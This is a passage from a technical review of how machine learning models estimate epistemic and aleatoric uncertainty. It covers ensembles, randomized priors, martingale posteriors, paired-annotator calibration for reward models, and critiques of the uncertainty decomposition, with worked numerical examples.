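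If four models predict 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, the mutual-information term is 0.53 bits. If we average the models in two pairs, each with one model at 0.1 and one at 0.9, both pairs predict 0.5. The mutual-information term between the pairs is then 0, even though we have no new information.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) demonstrated this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Grouping the classifiers into larger sub-ensembles reduced the mutual-information term on unfamiliar images, which were photographs of house numbers. This made it modestly harder to detect that the photographs were unfamiliar.

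Kirsch suspects that a wide network does similar averaging internally. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, widening the networks reduced the mutual-information term on both familiar images and unfamiliar ones (pictures of clothing), while accuracy stayed about the same. Detection of the clothing images improved slightly, so the term still ranked images usefully despite its lower values. Fellaji and Pennerath, whose experiment Kirsch was reproducing, found that detection got significantly worse when they trained such networks on CIFAR-10.

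To look for hidden disagreement, Kirsch extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network by switching off different weights. They disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. Kirsch regards this result as consistent with internal averaging but not proof of it. Kirsch selected sub-networks that differed as much as possible, which may have created some of the disagreement.

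Dern and colleagues' theory gives another reason for the shrinkage. With Gaussian features, the ensemble's variance is proportional to

1 / (number of features − number of training examples − 1)

With 20 examples, going from 100 features to 1,000 reduces the variance to about a twelfth, while the Gaussian process's posterior variance stays the same. Kirsch also cites a theory in which infinitely wide networks all converge to one predictor under certain conditions. These must include the networks' random starting outputs vanishing, because otherwise initialisation noise can remain, as it does in Young's formula. Width alone therefore doesn't eliminate disagreement, but it can change its scale, so a developer can't directly compare the amount of disagreement for a small reward model and a large one.

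### Giving each member its own prior

Ensembles may need a source of disagreement besides the data. If an agent has only ever received rewards of 0, every resample of its experience also contains only zeros, so all members may learn to predict 0 everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) add a second network with fixed random weights to each member and train the first so that the sum of the two fits the data. The trainable network compensates for the fixed one where there are data. Elsewhere, the fixed networks can keep the members' predictions different.

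For linear models with normally distributed noise and a normal prior, they prove that this produces exact samples from the posterior. The procedure for each member is:

1. Add random noise to the observed outcomes, with the same variance as the real noise.
2. Draw a set of weights from the prior and keep it fixed.
3. Fit a second set of weights so that the sum of the two predictions matches the noisy outcomes, with a penalty on the size of the second set.

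In Young's setting, drawing the starting weights from the prior has the same effect, because it makes α equal to τ. With nonlinear networks, the samples are no longer exact. *Bayesian Bellman Operators* (2021) predicts that they will still be a good approximation, but does not guarantee it.

Osband and colleagues also proved that duplicating the whole dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged if the dropout rate is fixed. Dropout therefore has the same flaw as the evidential losses, whose spread doesn't shrink as data accumulate.

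Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, connect the two approaches through one objective. They look for the distribution Q over network weights that minimises

average loss under Q + λ × divergence between Q and the prior

With the total log loss, the KL divergence and λ = 1, this is Bissiri and colleagues' formula for the Bayesian posterior. An ordinary ensemble corresponds to λ = 0. Wild and colleagues prove that each member ends at the local minimum of the loss that its starting weights lead to. If 80% of starting points lead to solution A and 20% to solution B, a large ensemble will split 80 to 20, even if the data and the prior make B far more probable.

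When λ is above 0, training also pulls each member's weights towards the prior and adds random noise, and the weights converge to a sample from the target distribution. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) guarantees convergence to the posterior by making members repel one another.

These guarantees hold in the limit of endless training, and two of Wild and colleagues' experiments suggest that practice is far from that limit. On eight regression datasets, neither of their two regularised methods consistently beat an ordinary ensemble. They attribute this to members getting stuck near the minimum where they began. In a toy problem with 2,000 minima, the 20 members of each kind of ensemble ended up in almost the same places.

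### Is dependence on a prior a fault?

A Bayesian could accept Young's formula and deny that it describes a defect. Given the same data, someone who was confident from the start that w₂ is close to 0 should be fairly sure of the prediction at (1, 1), while someone with no idea about w₂ should not. Any statement of ignorance depends on prior beliefs in this way. If α represents the developer's prior belief about the weights, the ensemble's variance accurately reflects the developer's uncertainty.

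This is a good answer when somebody has chosen the prior. But in a large reward model, it would be hard to say what belief about human preferences a given distribution of starting weights expresses. A prior can also be badly wrong even when it is applied correctly. If weights typically vary with a standard deviation of 1 and the developer assumes 0.1, the reported variance is a hundredth of what it should be, and more examples with inputs (1, 0) will never correct it.

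Misspecification, where the truth is not among the hypotheses, causes a different error. Suppose the true relation is y = x², but the learner considers only straight lines and sees inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the line y = x − 1/6. At x = 3, the learner predicts 2.83 with almost no epistemic uncertainty, but the true value is 9.

For a linear model, randomised prior functions sample from exactly this posterior, so they would reproduce the same false confidence. An ensemble that converges to this posterior would too. A more careful prior over slopes and intercepts wouldn't help, since every such prior excludes curves. A flexible network could fit the curve, but the proof of exact sampling wouldn't apply to it.

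Wild and colleagues argue that modern machine learning violates the assumptions behind Bayes' rule, and that developers should be free to choose other losses, divergences and values of λ. A larger λ can keep the distribution wide when the model is wrong. But the reported ignorance then depends partly on the developer's choice of λ, much as it depends on w in evidential learning.

### A posterior from predictions alone

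The argument from equal means applies only to losses on single outcomes. A model that learns to predict whole sequences can distinguish the fair coin from the trick coin, because two heads in a row are more likely with the trick coin.

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on the order of the outcomes. Bruno de Finetti proved that a model whose predictions for an endless sequence are exchangeable behaves as if it had a prior over the unknown probabilities and updated it by Bayes' rule. The model therefore has an implied posterior even if nobody wrote down a prior.

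Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, extract such a posterior by treating ignorance as missing data. Anyone who had seen every flip of a coin would know its bias. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw the next outcome from the model's prediction and add it to the data.
2. Predict again from the enlarged dataset, and continue until the quantity of interest, such as the share of heads, hardly changes.
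3. Repeat the whole simulation many times. The spread of the final values represents the epistemic uncertainty.

Every simulation of the fair coin ends with a share near 1/2, while the final share for the trick coin can be anything from 0 to 1. Fong and colleagues also started with ten observations from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and repeatedly simulated 1,000 more. The distribution of final estimates closely matched the exact posterior.

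The martingale condition is a weaker requirement that can replace exchangeability. A model's future predictions, averaged over the outcomes it simulates, must equal its present prediction. For example, after seeing a trick coin land heads once, a model might put the probability of heads at 2/3. Another head would raise this to 3/4, and a tail would lower it to 1/2. The model gives those outcomes probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so the weighted average is again 2/3.

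*Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) notes that the resulting martingale posterior is the standard posterior if the predictions are exchangeable. If they are not, the two can differ, according to *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025). Fong and colleagues call misspecification an open question for their framework. A model that predicts poorly will fill in the missing data wrongly, and the posterior's spread will reflect those errors.

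### Do language models meet the condition?

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested whether language models' average predictions drifted as they continued a list of random outcomes. Given 50 simulated coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more frequent when they generated 100 more. Given 100 numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated from Bayesian predictions in other versions of the test.

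With more coin flips, the implied epistemic uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 fell more slowly than a Bayesian's would. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few observations. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian pattern.

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) accepts that language models are not exactly Bayesian, but argues that the failures matter only as much as they worsen predictions. After 256 yes-or-no outcomes, the slightly smoothed predictions of two Qwen2.5 models had a log loss only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per outcome higher than the Bayesian predictions.

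That error is small for forecasting but large for measuring epistemic uncertainty, because after 256 outcomes a Bayesian's mutual-information term is only about 0.003 bits, several times smaller than either error. Falck and colleagues point out that one-step-ahead predictions don't determine epistemic uncertainty, and that determining it requires longer sequences.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a more ordinary use by having models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. In an example with Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five independently drawn answers reduced the drift, and so did fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones.

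Less drift didn't always mean better calibration. On a test of common sense, Llama's calibration error rose from 0.107 when it answered directly to 0.197 when it answered repeatedly after five starting answers. Adding fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.067. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale condition is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't guarantee calibration.

Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee that the method separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty correctly. Suppose two models each give answer A a probability of 60%. The first repeats whichever answer it draws first, so its probability for A ends at 100% in 60% of simulations and at 0% in the rest. The second draws each answer independently of earlier ones, so its probability stays at 60%. Neither model's probability drifts on average, so both meet the condition, but the method classifies all of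 the first model's uncertainty as epistemic and all of the second's as aleatoric. If the question has one correct answer, the second model's uncertainty is epistemic too, and the method has misclassified it.

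## Can repeated labels separate ignorance from chance?

Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate ignorance partly from random starting weights or a prior. Developers who collect two labels for the same input can estimate it from the data instead.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives an X-ray example. A model gives each of many scans a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, so that doctors would split evenly on it, or half the scans may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which are which. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the labels are an even mix in both cases. With two opinions per scan, the doctors disagree on about half the scans in the first case and none in the second.

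### What a second annotator reveals

The same reasoning works for preferences. Take a group of comparisons that a reward model can't tell apart, and let p be the true probability that an annotator prefers response A in one of them. Two annotators who answer independently both choose A with probability p². Across the group,

share where both choose A − (share of single labels for A)² = average of p² − (average of p)²

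The right side is the variance of p, which is the epistemic part of the variance. It measures how much the true probabilities differ among comparisons for which the model makes the same prediction. The table shows three groups of comparisons for which the model predicts 50%.

| True probabilities in the group | Both choose A | Annotators disagree | Both choose B | Variance of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
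| All 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 41% | 18% | 41% | 0.16 |
| Half 1, half 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.25 |

If both annotators choose A in 25% of the comparisons, people are evenly split on every comparison, and a better model couldn't predict the labels from the same text. If both choose A in 41%, people mostly agree, and the model doesn't capture something they can see.

### Training on pairs of answers

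In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model to do this calculation for each input, using data with two independent answers to every question. The model predicts the first answer from the question alone, and the second from the question and the first answer, with ordinary log loss for both. The researchers compare giving the model the first answer to letting a student peek at a neighbour's, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the subject.

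After training, developers need only the model's own candidate answer. They put it in the first position and measure how much more likely the model then finds the same answer in the second:

epistemic variance = P(answer) × (P(same answer again) − P(answer))

In the group with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the model first gives A a probability of 0.5. After seeing one annotator choose A, it should raise this to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. The variance is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, as in the table. If every comparison is an even split, the first answer doesn't help predict the second, so the probability stays at 0.5 and the variance is 0.

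A model is second-order calibrated if its reported variance is right in the following sense. Among all inputs for which it reports a mean m and a variance v, the true probabilities have mean m and variance v. Johnson and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs. A model whose predicted probabilities for pairs match the observed frequencies yields a second-order calibrated mean and variance, and each such mean and variance correspond to exactly one calibrated pair predictor. For a yes-or-no outcome, the conversion is

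P(both yes) = m² + v

P(both no) = (1 − m)² + v

The variance also limits how far the true probability is likely to be from the prediction. For at least 95% of inputs with variance v, the distance is at most √(v/0.05). With v = 0.0005 this limit is 10 percentage points, but with v = 0.16 it is above 1 and rules nothing out.

### Why the loss can now reward honesty

The impossibility result covers only losses that score one label at a time. For two flips of the same coin, someone who knows the coin is fair should give each of the four possible results a probability of 1/4. Someone who considers every bias equally likely should give two heads 1/3, two tails 1/3, and each mixed order 1/6. Each person expects a lower log loss from their own honest forecast than from the other person's. The person who knows the coin is fair expects 2 bits instead of 2.08, and the person who considers every bias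 equally likely expects 1.92 bits instead of 2.

The second label has to be a new one. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia et al., 2025) proves that if developers copy a single label into both positions, the method returns the total variance. In a group predicted at 50%, both copies would be A half the time, so the method would report a variance of 0.25 even if every comparison were a 50/50 split.

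### Images, digits and a frozen lake

Johnson and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10H, which has labels from at least 50 people for each of 10,000 small photographs. That many labels give a good estimate of the true probabilities, so the researchers could compare each method's reported variance with its actual squared error. They also made a harder version by scrambling the middle of each picture and randomly dividing every category into three. One of their networks, SNGP, is designed to register how far an input is from the training data. The values in the table are sums over the categories.

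| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported variance, harder version | Actual squared error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| SNGP with its usual estimate | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
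| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error almost tripled on the harder version, but its reported variance didn't change. For SNGP trained on pairs, the variance was close to the actual error on both versions, and accuracy on the original task matched the ensemble's at 94.9%. The other methods trained on the same two labels per picture but scored them separately, so the improvement comes from scoring the labels together.

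The method's advantage is smaller when nearly all the uncertainty is ignorance. In a single run with scrambled pictures but no extra categories, a crude method that attributes all uncertainty to ignorance was about as well calibrated as the ordinary network trained on pairs. The pair networks sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so Johnson and colleagues added a penalty to discourage them.

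For text, they trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". The wording varied at random, and the early digits came up more often in training. They measured the model's confidence in a statement as

P(statement) / P(same statement again)

If the model is calibrated on pairs, the share of false statements it generates is at most 1 minus its average confidence. The model had learned the 236th digit, an eight, and its confidence in "That's eight" was 1.0. It hadn't learned the 2,506th digit. Its confidence was 0.09 in a statement that this digit is seven and 0.53 in a statement that it is even, close to the one-in-ten and one-in-two chances of guessing correctly.

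But confidence sometimes rose above 1, which cannot happen with a calibrated model. It reached about 15,000 for a statement that "eight" has eight letters, because the model made this mistake in the first answer and was very unlikely to repeat it in the second. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend keeping only statements with a confidence close to 1. On this task, this filter did at least as well as filters that use a statement's total probability or group answers by meaning.

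In the navigation test, a model imitated experts who cross a frozen lake or walk around it. One of the lake's nine squares is unsafe. The experts always know which one, but the model is shown it only half the time. A straight path across covers three squares, so it is unsafe a third of the time if each square is equally likely to be the unsafe one. If experts take this path equally often whenever it is safe, the confidence formula gives it 2/3. The researchers rejected every path whose confidence differed from 1 by more than 0.05. This left only paths around the lake when the unsafe square was hidden. The model could still cross when shown the square, although this rule occasionally rejected safe paths.

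The model couldn't have learned where the hidden square was from more training data. The method measures what the model can't distinguish using its current inputs, whether more training or another input would fix that.

### What more than two labels reveal

With two labels per input, developers can estimate the mean and variance of the true probabilities but not their whole distribution. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues extend the method to k labels per input, which lets developers estimate the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ, where p is the true probability. They call a predictor higher-order calibrated if the distribution of probabilities it reports matches the distribution of true probabilities among the inputs it treats alike. As k grows, calibration on sets of k labels approaches higher-order calibration, and the gap is at most a constant divided by √k.

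The mutual-information term depends on more than the variance of the true probabilities. Suppose that half the true probabilities in one group of comparisons are 0.9 and half are 0.1. In a second group, 36% are 0.5, 32% are 1 and 32% are 0. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16, but the mutual-information term is 0.53 bits in the first and 0.64 bits in the second. Three annotators would all choose A in 36.5% of comparisons in either group. Telling the groups apart requires a fourth annotator, because all four would choose A in 32.8% of comparisons in the first group and 34.3% in the second.

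For yes-or-no outcomes, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues prove that two labels are enough to estimate aleatoric uncertainty if developers measure it by p(1 − p), as the variance decomposition does. Measuring it by entropy instead requires more labels and much more accurate calibration.

The method can also start from an ordinary model trained on single labels. Developers group new inputs by the model's prediction, collect k labels for each input, and replace the prediction with the distribution of label shares observed in the group. On CIFAR-10H, the aleatoric estimates became more accurate as k increased, and using more than two labels clearly helped. The pictures with the highest epistemic share mostly showed objects at odd angles or in tight close-ups, which people recognised easily. Those with the highest aleatoric share were mostly blurred or ambiguous.

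### Numerical answers

Foglia and colleagues extend pair prediction to numerical outcomes. If the model is calibrated on pairs, the covariance between its two predicted answers equals the variance of the true average outcome across inputs the model can't distinguish.

A network trained on wind-tunnel measurements of an aircraft wing section at four air speeds was tested at a lower speed. The average size of the covariance rose from 0.0009 to 0.0117, though the second figure varied widely over five runs. A study of propeller noise left one type of propeller out of training. The covariance was 139% higher for an omitted two-bladed propeller than for the training data, but only 49% higher for an omitted three-bladed one. When the three-bladed propeller was omitted, the training data still included propellers with two and four blades, so the network had less far to extrapolate. It also predicted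 the noise more accurately.

### Checking an existing model

Two labels can also test a model that nobody trained on pairs. Suppose it predicts q for an outcome whose true probability is p. With each label scored 1 or 0, the product

(first label − q) × (second label − q)

has an average of (p − q)². Developers can therefore estimate a reward model's squared error without knowing any true probabilities. If the model predicts 0.5 and the truth is 0.9, the annotators agree 82% of the time, giving a product of 0.25, and disagree 18% of the time, giving −0.25. The average is 0.16, the square of 0.4. Johnson and colleagues use this product to widen or narrow a model's reported variances until they support valid intervals, even if the model is badly calibrated.

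Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, show how to correct the mean and variance from any predictor of yes-or-no outcomes, including an ensemble. If an ensemble reports a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01 for many comparisons, but both annotators choose A in 41% of them, the corrected variance is 0.16. The method adds a little random noise to the predictor's outputs, and its guarantee applies to the noisy outputs. The error in estimating second-order calibration shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of label pairs, and no method can do much better in the worst case. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many pairs.

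This correction can adjust the scale of an ensemble's disagreement, but it can't separate inputs for which the members make identical predictions. If every member predicts 0.5 both for a comparison whose labels split evenly and for one the ensemble has failed to learn, the two comparisons get the same corrected variance.

A weaker test needs only one label per input. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among inputs that receive the same second-order distribution, the average outcome matches that distribution's mean. The test doesn't check the distribution's spread. Suppose the true probability of label A is 0.9 for half of the comparisons and 0.1 for the other half. A model that reports 0.5 with certainty for all of them passes, because half the labels are A.

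### Reward models with several labels

Little research applies these ideas to reward models, and no published reward model appears to train on pairs of labels in this way. Some reward models use several labels per comparison. Fang and colleagues average the votes, so three votes out of four for A become a training target of 0.75. But the log loss for an averaged vote equals the average of the losses for the individual votes. If a model gives two comparisons the same prediction, the total loss is the same whether both annotators choose A in the first and B in the second, or split on both. Averaging therefore removes the information that would separate ignorance from chance.

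*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses repeated annotations to test the aleatoric part of a model's prediction, by checking whether its predicted reward distributions match the spread of human ratings. It finds that ratings often form separate clusters instead of varying slightly around a mean, although 87% of the harmlessness examples had fully consistent annotations.

Developers could make a first attempt with existing data from MultiPref, whose four annotators per comparison give six pairs of labels. A model trained on these pairs would estimate its ignorance about a comparison, but a pessimistic penalty requires an estimate of its ignorance about a single response's reward. To get that estimate, developers could apply the numerical version of the method to two people's ratings of the same response. Once the model had learned how users rate a response, the covariance would be 0, so the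 penalty would not lower the score of a reply just because it divides opinion, as the frank feedback on a poem does.

### More labels or more comparisons?

A second label on the same comparison costs as much as the first but usually teaches a reward model less. If a comparison's true probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, the first label provides 0.53 bits of information about which it is, and the second adds 0.21. Labelling two such comparisons once each provides 1.06 bits, while labelling one of them twice provides 0.74. If the only goal is to learn what people prefer, the money is better spent on new comparisons. But single labels can't be used to measure how much the model still has to learn.

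Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues list this trade-off as an open question. One compromise is to train on single labels and collect pairs of labels only for a held-out set. In a group of comparisons predicted at 50%, an estimate of how often both annotators choose A has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 pairs and 1.6 with 1,000. With 100 pairs, developers could usually distinguish a rate of 25% from one of 41%, but they would need that many for every group they want to check.

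The number of labels needed rises faster when there are more possible answers. Five labels can produce only six different tallies when there are two options, but 2,002 when there are ten. Sometimes a second label is impossible, as with a patient's health outcome, because it happens only once. AI judges can supply repeated labels cheaply, but those labels show a reward model's epistemic uncertainty about the judge, which may differ from its epistemic uncertainty about people.

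### When the annotators are not independent

The calculation assumes that both annotators are drawn independently from the same population. Suppose people belong to two equally large groups, and in every comparison 90% of one group prefers A while 90% of the other prefers B. The population then splits evenly on every comparison, so the variance of p is 0. The result of the calculation depends on how developers recruit the two annotators.

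| How developers choose the annotators | Both choose A | Calculated variance |
|---|---|---|
| Independently from the whole population | 25% | 0 |
| Both from the same group, chosen at random each time | 41% | 0.16 |
| One from each group | 9% | −0.16 |

If one office labels each batch and offices differ in their views, the calculation counts a lasting difference of opinion as ignorance. A negative result is a sign of error, but a wrong positive result looks like a valid estimate. Labels also agree too often when annotators discuss their answers or when one person labels the same comparison twice. Developers can reduce the problem by assigning annotators to comparisons at random and having them answer independently.

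Independent annotators can also make the same mistake. If they all overlook a false claim in a response, both labels will favour that response, and once a model has learned to predict those labels, its estimated epistemic uncertainty will be zero.

### Responses outside the sample

The guarantees hold on average over inputs like those that received paired labels. Foglia and colleagues say their method has no guarantee on unfamiliar inputs, although a large covariance there is still a warning sign, since independent answers to the same question have zero covariance.

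Policy training produces such inputs because a reward model's input includes the response. As training proceeds, developers would have to collect new pairs of labels on the policy's own responses and recheck the reported variance against them.

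## Are two kinds of uncertainty enough?

Paired labels measure a reward model's epistemic uncertainty only on inputs similar to those that people labelled twice. When a policy starts producing new kinds of output, its developers need to know whether more labels would help and where to collect them, and they can't learn either from classifying the uncertainty as epistemic.

Researchers who doubt the split also object that different groups define the two kinds in conflicting ways, that the entropy measures fail some basic requirements, and that the two estimates rise and fall together in practice. Better estimators might fix the last problem, but they can't resolve the conflicting definitions.

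### Conflicting definitions

Kirchhof and colleagues describe a learner that has narrowed a coin's chance of heads to two possibilities, 0 and 1. Whether this learner has a lot of epistemic uncertainty depends on the definition.

| Meaning of epistemic uncertainty | This learner's uncertainty |
|---|---|
| How much the plausible models disagree | The highest possible, 1 bit |
| How many models are still plausible | Close to the lowest, since only two are left |
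| How far the input is from the training data | Depends on how much data lies nearby |

Penalties on uncertain rewards already use different ones of these meanings. Some are based on how much the members of an ensemble disagree, and others on how far an embedding is from the training data.

Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. In the earlier example of a learner that fits straight lines to y = x², the best line typically misses by about 0.07 on inputs between 0 and 1, even though the data has no noise. Some researchers count this error as aleatoric, because more data can't remove it while the learner is limited to straight lines. Others don't, because a learner that considered curves could remove it. A developer who follows the first convention may give up on an error that a better model would fix.

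*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes dropping both words and starting from a decision. The developer chooses a loss, and uncertainty is the loss to expect from the best action under current beliefs. If the belief is that an answer is right with probability 0.7, the uncertainty is 0.88 bits under log loss and 0.21 under squared error. If the task is simply to guess, and a wrong guess costs 1, it is 0.3. The split then becomes

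reducible uncertainty = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after unlimited new data

The result depends on the loss, how the model learns from data and how the developer gathers the data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* treats the mutual-information term as an estimate of this quantity, and often a poor one. For the trick coin before any flips, the term is 0.28 bits. Endless flips would remove none of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the next flip if the coin is in fact fair, and all of it if the coin always lands heads. The 0.28 is an average over the learner's beliefs and may be far off for any particular coin. In simulations, the term was closer to the amount of information the next observation would give about the model's parameters, which may be why BALD still picks useful points to label.

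Nobody has unlimited data, so the paper recommends estimating the reduction from a limited amount. This means simulating the new data, usually with the model itself. A model that is wrong about an unfamiliar region may therefore also be wrong about what it would learn from labels there.

### Requirements that the entropy measures fail

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, list properties that measures of uncertainty should have. The entropy measures violate at least these:

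| Requirement | What happens instead |
|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty is highest when every probability is equally plausible | It is 0.28 bits there, but 1 bit for the learner torn between 0 and 1 |
| Shifting a belief without changing its spread leaves epistemic uncertainty the same | Shifting a belief spread evenly over 0.3 to 0.7 up to 0.6 to 1 raises it from 0.039 to 0.068 bits |
| Spreading a belief out around the same mean raises total uncertainty | Total uncertainty doesn't change, because it depends only on the mean |

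Wimmer and colleagues give another example, in which the belief shifts from 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.85, and report that epistemic uncertainty rises from 0.04 to 0.08. The formula gives only 0.043 for the shifted belief, so the violation still occurs in this example but is small.

They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. The learner torn between 0 and 1 gets the highest score, even though it has ruled out every probability in between. The requirement that the uniform belief score highest, however, clashes with another on their list, which in its strict form is that spreading a belief out around the same mean must raise epistemic uncertainty. If each probability p in the uniform belief is replaced with 1 a fraction p of the time and with 0 otherwise, the result is the belief in 0 or 1, with the mean still at 1/2. That belief is more spread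 out, so the torn learner must score higher than the uniform one, and no measure can meet both requirements.

The weaker form of the spreading rule forbids only a decrease. Combined with the first requirement, it means the two learners must have the same value. Kirchhof and colleagues say the axioms imply a value near 0 for the torn learner, but that doesn't follow if the two values are equal.

A more serious objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of the two parts. A learner that knows nothing should have the highest possible total uncertainty and the highest possible epistemic uncertainty. If both measures have the same maximum, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even if the coin is fair. The entropy decomposition avoids this only by assigning 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty to a uniform belief about the coin's bias, before the learner has seen any flips. That number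 is a guess about the noise, and it depends on how ignorant the learner is.

Wimmer and colleagues saw signs of this in experiments with image classifiers. Real noise doesn't depend on how many examples a network has seen, but in three of four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as they added training data. The estimates also depended on the method. When they tested rectangle classifiers on irregular polygons, both estimates rose for an ensemble, but almost only the epistemic estimate rose for a Bayesian approximation built around a single network.

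### Two estimates that move together

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran the largest test of whether the estimates separate in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented 19 methods and evaluated them on 13 tasks with photographs from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The main results below are from ImageNet, where they tested 18 of the methods.

| Task | Kind of uncertainty it tests | Result |
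|---|---|---|
| Detect corrupted images | Epistemic | Large differences between methods; a Mahalanobis detector did best |
| Predict how much annotators disagree | Aleatoric | Rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 for nearly all methods |
| Rank the network's own errors | Total | Most methods close to an ordinary network; evidential networks better |
| Decline the most uncertain images | Total | Nearly all methods did well; evidential networks lost their lead because they were less accurate |

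Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over probabilities, which the entropy formula can split into aleatoric and epistemic estimates. Across ImageNet photographs, the rank correlation between the two was between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training data. To find out how much, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the annotators' actual disagreement with the models' epistemic estimates, calculated with a related formula, and found a correlation of at most 0.45.

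Each kind of estimate also worked well on the task meant for the other. The aleatoric estimates were almost always better than the epistemic ones at detecting corrupted images, and the epistemic estimates were good at predicting annotators' disagreement. The first result is partly expected, because blurring a photograph removes information and so should also raise a good aleatoric estimate. But that doesn't explain why the epistemic estimates, which should have had the advantage, did worse.

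The method relevant to reward models puts several heads on a shared network. It had the lowest correlation of the twelve and was the best at detecting corrupted images, but only when Mucsányi and colleagues chose the most effective way of turning its predictions into a score. With the scores from the entropy formula, it did no better than a single ordinary network. Nobody has run this benchmark on reward models. If the result carries over, penalizing the mutual-information term will also penalize responses that people simply disagree about.

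The researchers got much better separation by building the two estimates from different parts of a network. The Mahalanobis detector's scores and the entropy of an ordinary network's output had a correlation of only 0.15. However, they had trained that detector on corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and its advantage vanished at the next level of severity. All the networks had also finished training on large datasets, so there may have been little epistemic uncertainty left to detect.

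### When more of the same data can't help

Young makes a different argument, which would hold even if the estimates were perfect. Suppose there are two inputs, A and B, and all of a model's training data come from A. Labels at A are fair coin flips. The label at B equals a hidden bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and has no effect on the labels at A.

Theorem 1 follows almost directly. The model's prediction at B stays at 50% however many labels it receives at A. The bit determines the label at B, so the aleatoric part is 0 and the mutual-information term is 1 bit. A single label at B reduces that term to 0.

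Theorem 2 adds noise. If the label at B matches the bit only 90% of the time, the setup is equivalent to the earlier machine with a hidden switch. Labels at A leave the mutual-information term at 0.53 bits, while one label at B reduces it to 0.21 bits, two to 0.12 and three to 0.06. Young proves that the term keeps shrinking geometrically.

Theorem 3 applies this to the usual definitions. Many researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information and define it as the part that more training data would remove. In the noiseless example, the measure counts the whole bit as epistemic. By the definition it can't be epistemic, so it would have to be aleatoric, but the aleatoric part is 0. No classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition. Young therefore distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty:

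- aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if the hidden bit were known
- sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which more data from the same source would remove
- mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which only data from a different source would remove

Young argues that researchers' methods treat "reducible" as meaning reducible by more of the same data, though Young accepts that most researchers would reject that definition if asked. Kendall and Gal, for example, tested their epistemic estimate by training on a quarter, a half and all of a dataset, and the estimate fell as the data increased. An estimate that correctly stayed high at B would have failed this test.

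Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, proposes a different third kind of uncertainty, about whether the model has the right variables and categories. Young's learner has the hidden bit in its model and assigns a probability to each value. A learner whose model omitted the bit might predict B confidently and wrongly, and no calculation within that model would reveal the mistake. Fauriat offers no way to measure this kind of uncertainty and argues that none could exist within the model.

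### What an observation is worth

Theorem 4 gives the amount by which an observation reduces epistemic uncertainty about a target, such as the label at B:

value = information about the hidden fact − information about the hidden fact that would still be new after seeing the target outcome

The subtraction removes any information in the observation that is irrelevant to the target. The table gives the values in bits. In its last row, the hidden fact includes a second bit that doesn't affect B.

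| Observation | Information about the hidden fact | Still new after the target outcome | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label at A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label at B, without noise | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Label at B, right 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
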